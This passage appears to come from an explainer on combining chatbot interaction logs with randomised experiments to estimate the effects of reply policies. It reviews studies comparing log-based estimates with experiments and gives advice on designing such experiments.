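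| Estimator | 2,000 logged, 20 randomised | 2,000 logged, 200 randomised | 20,000 logged, 20 randomised | 20,000 logged, 200 randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. The experiment-only estimator does not use the log, yet its regret with 20 labels fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 when the log was larger. That difference is probably noise, and it is larger than most of the gaps between the methods. CVCI did no better with 200 randomised labels than with 20, and its results were close to those of the log alone, so it probably gave the experiment little weight here.

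In a coding test with 2,000 logged and 100 randomised outcomes, the best method depended on how Jin and Syrgkanis scored the code. When the score left out whether a patch fixed the bug and added up qualities such as its size and focus, Representation-EXP had 0.0039 less regret than the better of CVCI and the log alone. When fixing the bug had full weight, Representation-EXP had 0.0415 more regret than the better of those two. It summarised each patch using features that contained little information about whether the patch worked.

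### Why the log alone sometimes did well

Jin and Syrgkanis used real summaries and patches, but no real users chose between the systems. They built both the logs and the experiments by resampling the same stored outputs under rules they had set. In a sixth of the summarisation settings, the simulated user's type did not affect the choice of system, so there was no hidden confounding to remove.

The smallest experiments were also very noisy. They had 20 randomised labels spread over 20 systems, an average of one each, while the log had at least 2,000 labels. A biased log can still lead to the right recommendation if the bias is similar for every system, which is plausible here because all four types of user based their scores on the same four qualities.

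In the running example, bias makes the estimate from the help company's log 18 points too low. Noise would typically put an experiment with 20 users off by about 22 points, so the log would usually be closer, even though its estimate has the wrong sign. With more than about 30 users, the experiment's typical error is smaller than the log's, and it keeps shrinking as more users are added.

The company can safely combine the log and the experiment by using the log to predict outcomes and then adding the average prediction error in the experiment. The predicted success rate after direct answers is 56%, and users in the experiment do 9 points better, so the corrected estimate is 65%. After questions, the prediction is 64% and users do 9 points worse, so the corrected estimate is 55%. The log doesn't make the estimates more precise here, because everyone typed the same sentence and so gets the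 same prediction for a given reply. If recorded information explained half of the variation in success, the experiment would need only about half as many users for the same precision.

Jin and Syrgkanis found that this kind of correction can also add noise. It reduced the log-only estimator's error in the systems' average scores from 0.048 to 0.046 with 100 randomised labels, and to 0.031 with 800. But it increased the experiment-only estimator's error at every size they tested.

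### How log-based estimates have compared with experiments

Microsoft once switched on a Windows feature for randomly chosen devices while letting other users turn it on themselves. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) used December 2022 data from this release to check whether estimates from the voluntary users matched the experiment's results.

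The results differed between two outcomes measured on the same devices. For a general measure of performance, all five methods gave intervals that contained the experimental estimate once the researchers had dropped devices with little overlap. For the outcome that the feature was meant to change, the best methods estimated a 54% fall, while the experiment showed 43%. Adjustment barely improved on the raw comparison. The recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variation in this outcome, which was a warning sign. A standard sensitivity check suggested, correctly, that hidden confounding was unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the estimate was still about a quarter too large.

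Older studies of social media found larger errors. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, compared 663 Facebook advertising experiments with log-based estimates that used more than 5,000 facts about each user. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which an advert increased an outcome:

| Outcome | Experiment | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
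| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook chose adverts in auctions using constantly changing information, not all of which it kept for later analysis. The help company's missing notes are a smaller version of the same problem. A chatbot company that stores the complete input is more likely to get the right answer from its log.

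Storing inputs doesn't help when users choose the treatment themselves. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) compared log-based estimates with experiments for four Twitter settings that users could switch off. For personalised emails, phone notifications and timelines, the estimates suggested that personalisation reduced time spent on Twitter, but the experiments showed that it increased. For a filter that hid low-quality notifications, the estimates had the right sign but were 2.5 to 5 times too large. Weighting had made the groups being compared similar on almost all recorded characteristics, so the usual balance check didn't reveal the problem. Similar errors could occur when users choose their own chatbot or tone.

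### The closest comparison for chatbots

Phang and colleagues looked for signs of emotional use of ChatGPT both on the platform and in a randomised trial. On the platform, most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text ones. The trial assigned people to text or voice at random, and ChatGPT's own messages showed such signs more often in the text group than in either voice group. People who want a personal conversation may be more likely to choose voice, which would exaggerate the difference on the platform. But the trial and the platform aren't exactly comparable, because the trial's voice versions had special system prompts and many participants had assigned topics.

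The trial doesn't show whether heavy use causes loneliness. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, but they chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the full comparisons between voice and text, which adjust for time spent using the chatbot. Being assigned to voice could have changed that time, so the adjusted differences may not equal the effect of the assignment.

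Jin and Syrgkanis list a more direct test as future work, which would pair real deployment logs with randomised trials in the same deployment.

### What to randomise, and for whom

The help company should have the bot draft both a direct answer and a question from its complete input, then have software pick one at random to send. Both drafts are suited to the user, and the notes can't affect which one the user sees. The software should record both drafts, the probability of sending each, and which one it sent. If the company wants to compare whole bots instead, it should randomly assign each account to one bot and keep it there.

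Testing a few changes is better than testing many. Athey and colleagues point out that varying many features independently requires a large sample, and that some combinations may make no sense to users. Douglas and colleagues show that choosing each reply with equal probability minimises the worst-case error when a company doesn't know which policies it will evaluate or how well each reply works. If there are only two kinds of reply and their success rates are similar, an even split is also close to ideal for measuring the difference between them.

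The experiment should include a random sample of the users the company wants to learn about, especially those who almost always get the same kind of reply, because the log provides the least evidence about them. To limit the disruption, the company can include only 10% of conversations, but it then needs about 7,500 conversations to get 750 randomised ones. If one reply could be dangerous for some users, the company should exclude them using information available before the bot replies, though the result then doesn't apply to them.

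Some experiments need consent. Phang and colleagues argue that users should be told about experiments on emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. Volunteers may differ from other users, so A5 may fail. People can also drop out, and in the ChatGPT trial only 981 of 2,539 recruits finished. If the version they were given affected who stayed, the remaining groups were no longer fully comparable. The help company should therefore follow up everyone it randomised, including people who closed the chat.

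### Using the experiment to test the log

If the log is very large, its estimate of −8 has almost no sampling error. An experiment with about 115 users per group would then have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-point gap between that estimate and the true effect. Detecting the effect itself would take 376 per group, because the effect is smaller than the bias.

A small experiment that finds no difference from the log-based estimate is weak evidence that the estimate is right. With 115 users per group, the experiment's margin of error is about 13 points either way, so a bias of 5 points in the log-based estimate would usually go unnoticed. Detecting it would take about 1,500 users per group. Both estimates should cover the same kinds of user, replies, outcome and time period. The analyst should choose the log-based method before seeing the experiment's result, to avoid picking whichever method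 matches it.

*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use a trial to calculate a lower limit on the strength of hidden confounding. The help company can do a simple version with the sensitivity factor Λ, which limits how much hidden intent can change the odds of a direct answer. Its log is compatible with the experiment's 65% success rate after direct answers only if Λ is at least 1.7. The experiment therefore rules out weaker confounding, but it doesn't show how far above 1.7 the true value is. In this example, the true value is 4.

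A company that runs many experiments can also learn when its log is informative. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) uses a sample of advertising experiments to predict the effects of campaigns that were not tested in experiments. Measures that aren't causal effects, such as the click rate, can help with the prediction. The help company could run experiments on a random sample of its support topics and use the results to predict the effect of direct answers in the other topics. It would need a separate prediction for each outcome, since the Windows data gave a good estimate for one outcome and a poor one for another.
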